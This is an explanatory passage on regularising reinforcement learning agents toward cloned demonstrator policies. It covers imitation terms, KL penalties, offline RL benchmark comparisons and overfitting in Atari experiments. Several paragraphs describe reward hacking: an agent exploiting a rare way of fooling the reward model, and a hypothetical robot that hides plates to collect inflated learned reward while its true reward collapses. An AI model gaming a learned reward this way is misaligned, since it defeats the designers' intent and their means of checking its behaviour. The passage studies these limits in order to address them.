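Keeping a policy close to a demonstrator also preserves the demonstrator's faults. When Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the imitation term during training, the agent did better on Enduro, where the demonstrator had driven poorly, but worse on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it depended on the demonstrator's example. A designer who doesn't know how good the demonstrations are can't tell in advance whether removing the term will help.

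A KL penalty with weight β has the same difficulty, because it penalises useful discoveries and exploits alike. Suppose a Breakout player tunnels behind the wall so rarely that the cloned policy gives this tactic a probability of 0.1%. The learned reward for tunnelling then has to be about 6.9β higher than the reward for carrying on as usual before the agent prefers it. An equally rare way of fooling the reward model would need the same extra reward.

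Training can also become too restrictive when several constraints apply at once. *Unifying Stable Optimization* (2026) describes a conflict between the KL penalty, which keeps a language model close to its starting point, and the limit on the size of each update, which keeps it close to its current policy. The conflict grows during training because the current policy moves away from the starting point, and the model has to stay near both.

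The effect of this restriction depends on the recorded behaviour. Bai and colleagues report that TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset, scored an average of 0.13 on tasks in which a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, even with the true reward. IQL, which gives more weight to recorded actions that it estimates to be better, scored 58.79. TD3+BC did better than IQL on simulated hopping and walking, scoring 90.31 against 84.37. The two methods differ in other ways too, but imitating everything in a dataset is risky when little of it leads to the goal. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method that favours recorded trajectories with high returns, while also choosing actions with a high learned reward.

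If the cloned policy has memorised its demonstrations, the anchor holds the agent to a policy that works only in familiar conditions. In the first round of cloning in the Atari experiments, the network trained on each recorded step of Breakout about 60 times on average. The reward model was still untrained, so its random predictions added noise that helped limit overfitting. But the agents remained fragile. When the researchers accidentally covered the on-screen score in a slightly different place in the recordings than in the game, scores fell to zero on the games that relied most on demonstrations. Adding more noise and regularisation to the agent made it perform worse. More varied demonstrations, or practice in more varied conditions, might work better.

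A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's error is large enough. In the example with the plates, suppose the learned reward for hiding them is 20 instead of 5. With β equal to 2, the robot hides them 99% of the time and its average true reward falls to 0.01. A stronger penalty reduces the damage, but when the learned reward for hiding the plates is above about 18.5, no value of β makes the robot better than the cloned policy.

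The penalty fails because it is bounded and the reward model's error may not be. Always taking an action that the cloned policy takes 1% of the time incurs a penalty of 4.6β, however wrong the reward is. If the cloned policy takes the action once in a million times, the penalty is still only 13.8β. Bai and colleagues keep the reward model's output between −1 and 1 at each step. This limits the error on any one step, but over 500 steps the errors could still add up to 1,000.
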